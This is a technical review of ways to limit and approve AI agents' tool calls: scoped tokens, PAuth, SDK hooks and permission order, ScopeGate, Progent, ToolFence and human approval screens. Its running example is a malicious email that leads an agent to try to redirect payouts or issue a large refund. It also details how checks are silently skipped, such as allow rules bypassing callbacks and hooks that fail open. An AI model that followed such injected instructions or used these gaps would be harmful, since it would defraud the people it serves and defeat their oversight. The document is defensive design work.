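The system used for comparison is a simple one that gives one broad bearer token to every agent and lets the model decide which actions are proper. It was modelled on common practice, since a review of four agent frameworks found no built-in limits on delegated authority in three of them.

One experiment measured the damage that a compromised sub-agent could do, using 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource. With the shared token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions every time. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its assigned sub-task, 1.5 on average. In other tests, the broker withstood 11 direct attacks on its design, such as removing a condition from a token or using an expired one, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths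 of a second, far less time than a model needs to choose a tool.

The large gap between 1.5 and 8,100 follows from the set-up. A sub-agent with a token for everything can reach everything, so an environment twice as large would have doubled the second figure. Dantuluri and Sundi put more weight on the finding that a sub-agent's reach under the broker doesn't grow with the environment. Likewise, any sound digital signature should defeat 200,000 random or altered tokens. The tests are good evidence that this program of about 160 lines works as designed. They are weaker evidence of how it would perform in a working business, because no live model took part and the researchers had not connected the broker to the frameworks they examined. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product, and have not released the broker's code.

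As expected, one attack succeeded: the thief could present the victim's workload identity as well as the stolen token. The binding between token and holder is therefore only as reliable as the system that identifies each program. If an attacker takes over the support agent's machine and uses its keys, the broker will treat the attacker as the support agent.

The broker also can't check whether an agent makes good use of authority it properly holds. A sub-agent assigned to refund order 1042 can do so even if the customer lied about the kettle arriving broken.

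### A scope does not cover the details

Scopes have the same problem more severely because they are less specific. An agent with the `refunds:write` scope can refund 40 pounds or 4,000, to the customer who complained or to somebody else. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer", from an operation, such as "transfer $100 to Bob". OAuth scopes authorise operators. The researchers simulated calls that kept the right tool but changed the amount or the recipient, and authorisation by scope allowed all of them.

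One response is to define finer scopes. MCP allows a server to decide which scopes a call needs from its arguments, so the payment company could require a separate `refunds:large` scope for refunds above 100 pounds. This helps with a single threshold but becomes impractical once a service needs scopes for every combination of amount, recipient and order. Some limits also can't be set when the user gives consent, such as half the price of an order the agent hasn't looked up yet.

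The Rich Authorization Requests standard lets a client specify exactly what it wants permission to do, including the amount and payee of a payment. Sharma and colleagues object that each call then needs its own grant, so the user must again confirm every step. The Model Context Protocol makes the server responsible for further checks, and lists relying on a token's scopes alone as a common mistake. For a refund, for example, the payment company should at least confirm that the amount doesn't exceed the original payment.

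### Consent goes stale

Users normally grant scopes when they connect a service, before the agent makes any calls. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a token whose scope the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and has the right scope, so the deletion goes ahead. WorkOS, which sells login software, argues that this problem is worse for agents than for ordinary websites because agents run for days, work unattended, and may pause overnight and resume in the morning.

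Short-lived tokens don't solve this, because a program can hold a refresh token, a second credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user. Sam might connect the agent on Monday, and the agent might make its three-hundredth refund on Thursday with a token that is ten minutes old. The `auth_time` field would still show Monday, because renewing a token does not change it.

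A request for a wider scope doesn't establish that a user is present. Step-up authorisation concerns whether the token permits an action. Under the protocol, the authorization server interacts with the user only "if necessary", and a program acting on its own behalf can attempt the procedure without a user. RFC 9470, by Bertocci and Campbell, instead covers how recently and how securely the user logged in. If a server finds the login too old, it returns a 401 code with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can specify a maximum age in seconds or require a stronger login method. The client then sends the user to log in again and receives a token with a new `auth_time`.

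The payment company might want a login from the past five minutes before it changes a payout account. MCP's rules do not include RFC 9470, so the company has no standard way to ask an MCP client for this. WorkOS warns against using a scope request instead, since the agent would gain authority because nobody seemed to be watching. It recommends a separate approval page that requires a fresh login and ties the approval to the user and the exact arguments of the call. The link to the arguments is needed to show that Sam wants this account number, since a recent login only shows that Sam is at the desk.

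### Authorising the task instead of the scope

Sharma and colleagues propose authorising agents by task instead of by scope. Their system, PAuth, which first appeared in March 2026, treats a user's specific request as permission for exactly the calls needed to carry it out, with the values those calls should have.

Suppose Sam writes, "Refund half the price of order 1042." PAuth would handle the request in five steps.

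1. Sam's software signs the text, so the agent can't alter it, and the text goes to the shop's order server and the payment company's server together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. A language model at each server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. This model doesn't read the customers' emails.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of that program that determine each call. Sharma and colleagues call the result a slice. For the payment company, it is `issue_refund(1042, look_up_order(1042).price / 2)`.
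4. When the agent looks up the order, the order server returns the price, 80 pounds, in a signed "envelope" that also records which call produced it.
5. When the agent requests the refund, the payment company verifies the envelope, calculates half of 80 and compares the result with the requested amount. It accepts 40 pounds for order 1042. For any other amount or order, it asks Sam.

The agent can still try anything, but it can't forge an envelope because it doesn't have the order server's signing key, and a call that fits no slice goes to the user by default. The same method can enforce conditions. If Sam had asked for a refund only when the order cost less than 100 pounds, the payment company would also check the signed price against that limit.

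To test PAuth, the researchers adapted 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping, most of them from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. They also created 634 improper calls that changed a value, used an unnecessary tool or skipped a condition. They ran each task in its original wording and, where that was vague, also in a version with the missing details filled in.

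| | Tasks completed without asking the user | Improper calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 71 of 100 | 634 of 634 |
| Refined wording | 100 of 100 | 634 of 634 |

"Stopped" here means the system asked the user. Translating a task cost between $0.002 and $0.038 on average, depending on the model and the type of task, and every participating server has to pay for its own translation. In return, the user avoids many questions. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, any of which the user might otherwise have had to approve.

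These results are impressive for tasks that the user can state exactly, but the shop's tasks are more like the 29 that led to questions. "Deal with the overnight emails" doesn't specify which orders to refund or how much, because those details are in the emails. PAuth represents each missing detail with a placeholder that no actual value can match, so every refund would go to Sam for approval. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent first read the material and then propose a more precise task for the user to sign, with the values it has filled in highlighted. Sam would receive one list of refunds each morning instead of thirty separate questions. But the agent that writes the list has also read the malicious email. If the list includes a new payout account, Sam has to notice it, and PAuth's security explicitly depends on users reviewing each task carefully.

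It also depends on the model at each server translating the task correctly. GPT-4.1 did so for all 100 refined tasks, and three other models did so for the subsets the researchers gave them. A translation error would usually block a proper call, because it would permit an improper one only if the wrong slice happened to match the attacker's values. That argument is weaker if an attacker can influence the translation. Sharma and colleagues rule this out because the translating model has no access to outside data, but it does read descriptions of other servers' tools. A malicious server could put instructions in those descriptions, and none of the 634 improper calls tested this attack.

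PAuth also reduces privacy, because a server must read the task to check a call against it. The payment company would see Sam's whole request, including any parts that concern other services. PAuth doesn't distinguish between an agent's sessions when it authorises the agent, so each server must itself prevent the agent from repeating an approved refund in another session.

Companies could adopt the method gradually. Where a service doesn't support it, the shop could run a trusted intermediary that holds the OAuth token, checks each call against the task and only then contacts the service. The payment company would still see only `refunds:write`, and the security of the refunds would depend on the intermediary.

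## How do callbacks and rules check a call before it runs?

A token with the scope `refunds:write` permits a refund of any size, but the shop's program has the amount before it contacts the payment company. Agent frameworks, which are code libraries for building agents, let the shop add its own check at that point. The check can be a callback, which some frameworks call a hook, middleware or a guardrail. For simpler decisions, the shop can put a rule in a settings file without writing any code, such as one that denies `change_payout_account`.

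### Callbacks that observe and callbacks that deny

A callback can stop a tool call only if it runs before the tool does. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents, a `PreToolUse` hook runs at that point. According to Anthropic's documentation, it can allow a call such as a refund, deny it, send it to a person, postpone it or change its arguments. A `PostToolUse` hook runs after the money has been sent, but it can still log the refund or rewrite the result that the model reads.

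A `PreToolUse` hook can't deny a call if it returns an "async" output, which lets the agent continue without waiting. Async output suits a hook that copies each call to a logging service, but a hook that enforces a refund limit has to make the agent wait.

Some callbacks can block a tool call and others only report it, but the word "callback" is used for both. In LangChain, a widely used framework, Mellafe Zuvic found that callbacks report tool calls but that their return value doesn't block them. LangChain also has middleware, which can block a call. If a shop wrote its refund limit as a LangChain callback, it would log excessive refunds but not stop them.

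### One refund in six steps

Suppose the shop builds its agent with the Claude Agent SDK, and the model calls `issue_refund` for 40 pounds on order 1042. Anthropic lists the SDK's checks on such a call in sequence.

1. The SDK runs the shop's hooks. If a hook denies the refund, the SDK blocks it. If a hook allows it, the SDK still applies the deny and ask rules.
2. The SDK checks the deny rules. If one matches, it blocks the refund, whatever the hook returned.
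3. The SDK checks the ask rules. A match sends the refund straight to step 6 for confirmation.
4. The SDK applies the permission mode, a setting for the whole session. The mode `bypassPermissions` approves nearly every call that reaches this step, and `acceptEdits` approves file edits. In `auto` mode, a second model reviews actions such as shell commands. In the default mode, the refund goes on to step 5.
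5. The SDK checks the allow rules. If the shop has listed `issue_refund` as an allowed tool, the SDK approves the refund and runs it.
6. If no earlier step has settled the matter, the SDK runs `canUseTool`, a callback that the shop writes. It might show the refund to Sam or apply a limit in code. In `dontAsk` mode, the SDK skips this step and denies the refund.

Deny rules apply before the permission mode and the allow rules, so a permission granted carelessly can't override a prohibition. Similarly, if several hooks run on one call and disagree, a denial takes priority over any other result.

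### The check that never runs

This order also means that the SDK can skip a check in `canUseTool`. Suppose the shop puts a 100-pound limit there. Sam gets tired of confirming small refunds, so a developer adds `issue_refund` to the allowed tools. An email then leads the model to attempt a 4,000-pound refund. The SDK approves the call at step 5 without running `canUseTool`, so it never checks the limit. Anthropic's documentation describes such checks as "silently bypassed". The `bypassPermissions` and `acceptEdits` modes can also make the SDK skip `canUseTool` by approving a call at step 4.

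Anthropic's remedy is to put the check in a `PreToolUse` hook, which runs at step 1, before anything can approve the call. Its denial holds even in `bypassPermissions` mode. The TypeScript version of the SDK also prints a warning for two configurations that cause the problem: `bypassPermissions` mode, and an allowed-tools entry that is only a tool's name. It doesn't detect allow rules in settings files, so the lack of a warning doesn't prove that the check runs.

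The setting's name, `allowed_tools`, is also confusing, because the setting approves the listed tools in advance but doesn't remove the others. If a developer lists only the tool for reading files and turns on `bypassPermissions`, the SDK also approves shell commands and file edits. For an agent that runs unattended, Anthropic suggests combining the list with `dontAsk` mode, which denies every call that would otherwise produce a prompt.

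### When the check fails or misses the action

A hook is ordinary code and can crash. A check fails closed if an error blocks the action and fails open if an error lets it through. By default, a `PreToolUse` hook that crashes fails open, because the call continues to step 2. If the shop has also listed `issue_refund` as an allowed tool, the refund goes out without any check of the amount.

Recent versions of the SDK have an `onFailure` setting that blocks the call if the hook crashes. It doesn't help if the hook catches its own error and returns an empty answer, because an empty answer doesn't block the call. If a hook exceeds its time limit, which is ten minutes by default, the SDK blocks the call even without this setting.

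A working hook can still miss the action it should prevent. Anthropic's example hook protects a file of secret settings by checking the tools that write and edit files, so it doesn't run if the model writes to the file with a shell command. It also misses the file on Windows, where paths contain backslashes instead of the forward slash it looks for. Deny rules on file paths block more ways of reaching the file, including some shell commands, but a script that opens the file itself can get past them, and only a restriction in the operating system would stop it.

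A hook on `issue_refund` protects the shop's money only if the agent has no other way to issue refunds. If the agent also had a general tool for sending web requests and the shop's payment credentials, it could issue a refund without triggering the hook.

### How other frameworks compare

Other frameworks have similar checks but deny calls in different ways. In LangChain, a middleware function called `wrap_tool_call` receives the call and a handler, which is a second function that runs the tool, according to a copy of the source code published by Supermodel Tools. The middleware can refuse the refund by returning a result without using the handler. Microsoft says Python middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework can similarly stop a call by not invoking the next step, or can stop it by raising a special exception.

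Google's *Types of Callbacks* describes how its Agent Development Kit runs a check before it runs a tool. If the check returns a dictionary (a set of named values), the framework uses that as the tool's result and skips the tool. OpenAI's Agents SDK has checks called guardrails, which are attached to individual tools. A guardrail can reject one call with a message to the model or stop the agent's whole run.

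| Framework | What the check receives | How it denies a call | What happens on an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph middleware | The call, the tool, the agent's state and the handler | Returns a result without using the handler | The tool stays unused if the error comes before the handler |
| OpenAI Agents SDK guardrails | The tool call | Rejects it with a message, or stops the run | An exception stops the run or goes to a default error function |
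| Google Agent Development Kit callbacks | The tool, its arguments and the context | Returns a dictionary in place of the tool's result | A separate callback handles exceptions from the tool |
| Microsoft Agent Framework middleware | The function and its validated arguments | Omits the next step, or raises an exception | The tool stays unused if the error comes before the next step |

The entries on errors for LangChain and Microsoft reflect how their middleware works. The tool runs only when the middleware's code reaches the line that runs it, so a crash before that line prevents the refund unless the developer's code catches the error and carries on. In LangChain, a check written only for synchronous code raises an error when the agent runs asynchronously.

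Google's design makes it easier to approve a call by accident. The tool runs if the check returns `None`, which a Python function also returns when the developer forgets the return statement. An empty dictionary blocks the call, but not reliably. If the shop registers a list of callbacks, the framework goes on to the next one after an empty dictionary, and the refund goes through if that next callback only logs the call and returns `None`.

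Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, the manual for a commercial add-on to OpenAI's SDK, tells developers to return an explicit rejection and never to signal a denial by raising an exception. OpenAI notes that the SDK's tool guardrails run only on the function tools that developers have attached them to, so a new tool has no check until someone adds one. They don't cover the tools that OpenAI hosts, such as web search.

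Middleware can also fill in values that the program already has. *Middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework* describes extra arguments that the middleware passes directly to the tool. The shop could use these to supply the customer's original payment card.

Because small details matter so much, the shop should test its check by making it fail. For Claude hooks, Anthropic suggests making the callback raise an error, asking for a tool call and confirming that the SDK blocks it. The same test would work in any of these frameworks.

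### What the frameworks do by default

These checks exist only if a developer writes them. Two audits in 2026 examined what happens when developers don't. In one, Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of specific versions of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but none checks by default whether the values in a particular call are authorised.

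LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model gave, usually check the form of the arguments, and then run the tool. LlamaIndex does much the same. If no tool has that name, it reports this to the model but doesn't treat the attempt as a security event. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and relies on the limits of the account key, but it passes on the amount, currency and customer that the model chose. Mellafe Zuvic didn't audit Stripe's remote MCP server, which may have further checks.

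He also demonstrated the gap with working code. He built a payout tool in LangChain and connected it to a simulated payment service. When he replaced the model with a fixed output that asked to change the payout account to an attacker's, LangChain made the change.

Dantuluri and Sundi compared LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP with eight requirements for agents that delegate to one another, such as narrowing authority at every handover and making decisions outside the model. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation rules. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the requirements by default. MCP met some, because its tokens are short-lived and work at only one server, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent delegates to another.

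"By default" here means that the developer has added no check. The audits don't show that the frameworks are unable to check a call, and LangChain's middleware can. Neither audit counted how many working applications leave the defaults in place. The gap isn't a defect in the usual sense, since, as Dantuluri and Sundi note of the frameworks, "none claims to be an authorization system". Their finding on LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's, which was reached by a different method.

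The defaults still matter, because a developer who connects a refund tool and sees it work may assume that the framework checks more than the tool's name. The Claude Agent SDK, which neither audit covered, is stricter in one respect, because its default mode denies a call that needs approval if nothing approves it. But once the shop lists `issue_refund` as an allowed tool, the SDK approves refunds of 40 pounds and 4,000 pounds alike.

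### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic wrote ScopeGate, a small program that fills this gap. It runs between the model and the tools and makes its decision without a model. A simplified version of the procedure follows.

```
decide(call, context, policy):
    if call.tool is not in policy:
        deny (scope)
    rule = policy[call.tool]
    for each argument that rule restricts:
        if its value is not in the approved set:
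            deny (authorisation)
    if rule covers money:
        if amount is not a finite number from 0 to rule.ceiling:
            deny (money)
    if rule requires an idempotency key and context has none:
        deny (idempotency)
    allow

if any error occurs: deny
```

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets a payment company recognise a repeated request, so it doesn't pay twice. The key must come from the shop's program, not the model.

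Suppose the shop's policy lists both tools. For `change_payout_account`, the approved set contains only the shop's own account. When the malicious email leads the model to propose the attacker's account, ScopeGate denies the call at the authorisation check. The policy caps `issue_refund` at 100 pounds. The refund of 40 pounds for order 1042 passes every check if the program has supplied a key, but a refund of 4,000 pounds fails at the money check.

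The policy must come from a source that the model can't influence and stay the same throughout the conversation. Otherwise, an email that alters the call could also alter the policy. This makes ScopeGate rigid. If the owner wants to use a new bank account, someone must first add it to the approved set by hand. The fixed ceiling also allows a refund of 90 pounds on a kettle that cost 40. And because the procedure keeps no running total, it would allow fifty refunds of 100 pounds.

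Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate in three ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 48 prepared attacks, such as invisible characters, lookalike letters and malformed amounts | None got through |
| A model that attacked for 40 rounds and saw the reason for each denial | None of 29 unauthorised calls got through |
| 10 legitimate calls | None denied |

ScopeGate also stopped every unauthorised payout that the two cheap models attempted in his replica of a payment assistant. The prepared attacks had already exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which checked whether the amount was greater than the ceiling. That comparison is always false for "not a number", a special value computers use for undefined results, so the amount passed. The current version requires a finite number within the range. None of the audited frameworks had this bug, but a shop that wrote its own refund limit could easily repeat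 it.

The results are good evidence that the program enforces its policy, but weaker evidence that it would suit a working shop, because ten legitimate calls are too few to estimate how often it would obstruct staff. Mellafe Zuvic also designed both the program and the tests.

### Who writes the rules?

ScopeGate's operator has to know the right values before the agent starts work. Three other systems avoid this. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to write the rules and revise them as the agent works. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), users grant access to particular parts of an application. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) derives limits from the user's request.

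| System | Who writes the rules | Who can add permissions during a task |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | The operator | Nobody |
| Progent | A model, from the task and the tools' results | An approver, such as the user |
| AC4A | Developers describe the resources, and users grant permissions | The user, or a model in the least secure mode |
| ToolFence | A model, from the user's request and a reviewed list of tools | A second model |

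#### Progent

Each Progent rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the calls that match. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When Sam asks the agent to deal with the overnight email, the initial policy might allow only `read_email`. After the agent reads the complaint about the kettle, the model proposes rules that allow the agent to look up and refund order 1042. After the agent looks up the price, the model proposes limiting the refund to that amount.

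Before any change takes effect, an SMT solver (a program that solves problems in formal logic) compares the old policy with the new one. If the new policy only removes permissions, Progent applies it automatically. If it adds any, an approver has to agree. The price limit therefore takes effect at once, while the permission to refund needs approval.

Mellafe Zuvic calls it circular to let a model set its own limits, because one malicious email could corrupt both the call and the policy. Progent only partly solves this problem. If the email makes the model propose access to `change_payout_account`, the solver will detect the addition and Progent will hold it for approval. But the solver can't tell a proper addition from a malicious one, so the kettle refund and the payout change both reach the approver as new permissions prompted by an email. The shop can configure Progent to reject all additions,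 which would block both, or to accept them all, which would remove the protection.

Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that agents stayed useful on both. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but an agent handling a morning of complaints about thirty different orders would probably need approval more often. The results may also depend on who writes the policy. Progent did less well with policies the PRISM researchers wrote for their comparison, although that test measured something different.

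#### AC4A

AC4A attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. An application arranges its resources in a hierarchy, such as years, months and days in a calendar. A permission combines part of that hierarchy with an action, for example reading June 2026. The application's developer writes a function that works out the set of permissions each tool call needs. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the user has granted from this set and allows the call only if nothing remains.

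In one demonstration, a user let an agent read the calendar for June. AC4A blocked the agent from reading July. It also blocked the agent from adding an event on 29 June, because the user hadn't granted the "create" action. The same permissions worked when the agent used the calendar through a web browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the page. In the shop, Sam could permit refunds on order 1042 whether the agent used `issue_refund` or the payment company's website.

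AC4A can't yet compare amounts, so in Sharma and Grossman's example, allowing a purchase only below $200 would need its own entry in the hierarchy. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so Sam's permission for one refund on order 1042 would cover a second. In the least secure mode, a model creates whatever permissions the agent lacks, which Sharma and Grossman say offers no security beyond a log.

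The AC4A paper presents the work of describing every call and web page as the main practical obstacle, and its sample code shows how easily a description can go wrong. The code chooses the action from words in the call's name and treats any name without a word such as "create" or "update" as reading, so a call named `delete_event` would need only permission to read. The evidence for AC4A is two demonstrations, a game of noughts and crosses and a flight booking, in which the researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not how many attacks it would stop.

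#### ToolFence

In ToolFence, a model reads only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools before the agent starts. It writes a permission for each call the task should need, including where each sensitive value must come from. If Sam writes "Refund order 1042 in full", the order number has to match the request and the amount has to match the price that `look_up_order` returned. The permission covers only one refund, so ToolFence would block a repeat.

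Ordinary code then checks every call against these permissions, an approach similar to PAuth's. When a call needs a permission that the first model left out, ToolFence sends the call to a second model for approval. If the user made a vague request such as "Deal with the overnight emails", the second model would probably have to review many refunds.

Li and colleagues measured what each part contributes by removing it. They used Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, and also tested a simpler design in which a model judges every call.

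| Set-up | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.4% | 40.1% | 1.0× |
| A model judges every call | 7.0% | 42.0% | 3.6× |
| ToolFence | 5.1% | 44.3% | 1.8× |
| ToolFence without argument checks | 24.0% | 45.0% | 1.7× |
| ToolFence without the second model | 4.8% | 35.8% | 1.5× |

Removing the argument checks let through nearly five times as many attacks, even though ToolFence still controlled which tools the agent could use. This directly supports Mellafe Zuvic's claim that limiting tools is not enough. ToolFence's advantage over a model that judges every call was greater in speed than in security. ToolFence's second model mostly helped the agent finish its work. Without it, the agent completed fewer tasks than with no defence at all, because the first model had not predicted some necessary steps.

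On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against ToolFence with any of the four models that Li and colleagues tested. ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attackers spread their instructions over several records that the agent reads one after another. With Qwen3-max, it reduced the attack success rate from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues explain that such attacks can make a harmful action look like a necessary step, so the second model may approve it.

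In a separate test, ToolFence wrongly allowed five calls, all from one banking task. The user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's, so the number came from a permitted source. The same could happen in the shop if the owner copied "new bank details" from a fraudulent letter into a request to the agent.

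## How does approval of each operation work?

With per-operation approval, the program pauses before a call runs and asks a person. A limit in code can block a 4,000-pound refund, but it can't detect whether Sam would rather send the customer a new kettle. The agent frameworks differ in which answers they accept and how they handle the wait.

### From the pause to the refund

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes the full cycle in the company's Agents SDK. For the kettle, it works as follows.

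1. The developer marks `issue_refund` as needing approval. This can apply to every call, or a function can decide from the arguments, for example by asking only about refunds above 25 pounds.
2. The model returns a call to refund 40 pounds on order 1042. If the SDK has no stored decision for that call, it pauses the run and gives the shop's program the agent's name, the tool's name and the arguments.
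3. The program converts the paused run to text and saves it in a file, a database or a queue.
4. The program shows Sam the refund, and Sam approves or rejects it.
5. The program reloads the run, records the decision and resumes from the same point. The refund runs only if Sam approved it. If the model proposes another refund, the cycle starts again.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* adds that the same pause occurs when a sub-agent makes the call. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes a similar feature, still marked experimental, that can also collect structured data such as a corrected amount.

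Saving the run lets the agent wait while Sam is in a meeting or asleep. Cloudflare, a hosting company, says its version can wait for months without keeping the agent running. In the Claude Agent SDK, the `canUseTool` callback can also wait indefinitely, but the shop's process must keep running. For longer waits, Anthropic recommends a hook that defers the call, so the process can exit and resume later. The shop may have changed its tools or prompts by then, so OpenAI advises storing a version number with the saved run.

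Sam may decide that a broken lid is worth 20 pounds instead of 40. The Claude Agent SDK and LangChain both let a reviewer change the arguments before the call runs. Anthropic says that in its SDK the model receives the result but isn't told that anyone changed the call. Unless the result states the amount, the agent may tell the customer to expect 40 pounds. LangChain by default adds a note that a human reviewer replaced the call. LangChain also advises reviewers to make only small edits, because a large one can lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once.

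### When a rejection doesn't hold

LangChain's documentation warns of several problems that can occur after a person answers, including a rejected call running anyway. A developer can add a condition that decides which calls need review, and LangChain checks it again when the agent resumes. Suppose the shop requires review only outside opening hours. The agent proposes a refund at 8:50, Sam rejects it, and the program resumes the run at 9:05. The condition is now false, so LangChain ignores the rejection and the refund goes through. A condition based only on the call's arguments avoids this, because the arguments stay the same.

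If Sam answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the tools for the valid answers can run while their requests still appear pending. If Sam then answers those requests again, the refunds run twice. LangChain recommends validating the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

Another reply, `respond`, is meant for tools used to get an answer from the user. The model treats this reply as a successful result, so if the shop's screen used it to refuse a refund, the model would proceed as if the customer had received the money.

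### What the person needs to see

Suppose the malicious email leads the model to call the payout tool, and the program asks Sam for approval. It could show the call in its raw form:

```
change_payout_account(account_number="55307718")
```

It could also describe the effect:

> This change would pay all of the shop's future takings into account 55307718 instead of its current account, 20841193. The new number comes from an email that arrived at 02:14 from outside the shop, and it does not appear in your request. You can change the account back, but you may not recover money paid out in the meantime.

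Both describe the same call. The second gives Sam a reason to refuse it, but most of the information it gives isn't in the call, so the program has to look up the current account and record where each value came from, as ToolFence and PAuth do. For a refund, the program should also show the amount next to the order's price.

Ordinary code should write this description, because the model's own account may be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents and found that the most common error was a mismatch between what an agent reported and what it did. In one case, the activity list showed that the agent had selected 4 July as the date, but the screenshot showed 9 July. An attacker's email could also influence a description written by the model. The agent framework Letta lets an approval screen show the file path that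 triggered a check and a preview of the proposed changes, so the reviewer doesn't depend on a summary.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. The practitioners' decisions depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They understood an agent mainly from what they could observe, such as its output and logs, and were less sure how it used their data. The researchers recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible and distinguish what the agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

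They also recommend distinguishing the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. If Sam rejects a refund of 40 pounds, the agent may reasonably propose 30. If Sam meant that this customer should get a new kettle instead of a refund, the program needs a way to record that.

### The approved call must be the one that runs

An approval protects the shop only if nothing changes between Sam's answer and the payment. OpenAI's SDK ties each approval to the identifier of a specific call. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe a stricter design. The program computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail of the action changes. It stores the digest with the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later and a random number that works only once. Before acting, it computes the digest again and rejects the call if the digest differs, the approval has expired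 or someone has already used the number. It also rechecks the circumstances, which in the shop would catch a refund another employee had already made by hand.

Payment law has a similar rule for people who approve their own payments. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, a chapter of a European regulation, requires the payment company to tell the payer the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total amount and the specified payees, according to the European Banking Authority's page *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*.

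This kind of binding ensures that the program carries out what the person approved, but the description they approved may still be false. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to a recorded proposal and tests it on loan payments. Even when the approver accepted everything, a separate check in code refused every payment that the model declared to be above its limit. But the system doesn't compare the model's declaration with its source, so it made seven payments for which the declaration had understated the request.

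### What can a person approve at once?

If Sam has thirty refunds to consider, separate questions take time, so frameworks and researchers offer larger units of approval.

| What Sam approves | Example | What then runs without another question |
|---|---|---|
| A single call | 40 pounds for order 1042 | Nothing |
| A tool for the session | `issue_refund` until the run ends | Every refund, whatever the amount |
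| A bounded set of calls | Refunds of up to 50 pounds on last night's complaints | Refunds within those limits |
| A plan | A list of twelve orders and amounts | The listed refunds |
| A checkpoint | The agent's work on the first ten emails | The work up to the next checkpoint |

A plan limits the agent only if it states the orders and amounts, and if code checks each later call against it. Otherwise Sam has approved only a statement of intent, and a malicious email that the agent reads afterwards can still change what the agent does.

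When users approve a bounded set of operations, it is hard to express the right boundary and to withdraw the approval later. AC4A lets users grant access to parts of an application. A user can write a request, such as access to the calendar for July, and a model turns it into a formal permission for the user to review. Sharma and Grossman note that two permissions can overlap, so removing one may leave the access in place through the other. The user has to keep track of these overlaps.

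At a checkpoint, unlike with the other units, the person reviews work the agent has already done. Checkpoints suit drafts and spreadsheets, which the agent can redo, better than payments.

### How "always allow" turns consent into a rule

Many approval screens offer a button to stop further questions. OpenAI says the `always_approve` option in its SDK applies the decision to later calls of the same tool for the rest of the run. The Claude Agent SDK can preserve the decision across sessions. It suggests a permission rule along with the request, and if the program accepts a suggestion meant for local settings, the SDK writes the rule to a file so that later sessions skip the question for every matching call.

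The user approved one refund, but the software recorded a standing rule. If that rule contains only the tool's name, it also allows a £4,000 refund next month. Like any allow rule, it makes the SDK skip limits set in `canUseTool`.

A narrower rule may still be wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites tests with simulated users in which an assistant turned single decisions into broader rules that didn't always fit later cases. Salerno and colleagues warn against learning preferences from repeated approvals, since someone may approve ten refunds in a row out of fatigue.

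### Conleash: approval with a boundary

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to keep the convenience of "always allow" without approving everything a tool can do. Its program, Conleash, runs between an agent and its MCP servers. In one example, an agent answering a product inquiry asks to search for prices in the folder `/project/sales/`. An ordinary "always allow" would later let it search the user's whole home directory. Conleash instead offers to allow searches of the current file or of the sales folder, and asks the user again if the agent tries to search beyond what was allowed.

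To compare calls, Conleash reduces each one to a boundary with four parts: where the data comes from (lᵢ), where it goes (lₒ), whether it is sensitive (τ), and the effects of the call, such as reading, writing or deleting (E). If φ is the boundary of the new call and φ′ is one that the user has approved, the call may run when

φ ⊑ φ′ ⟺ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′).

The symbol ⊑ means "no broader than", so permission to read a folder covers reading one file in it, but not deleting that file. When several rules apply, Conleash follows the most specific ones. If those conflict, it asks the user.

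Users can also write prohibitions in plain language, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients", and no later approval can override them. Conleash tracks sensitive data between calls, so if the agent compresses a sensitive file into an archive and then tries to email it to an external recipient, Conleash still blocks the email. A language model translates each call and prohibition into formal terms, and a logic program makes every decision.

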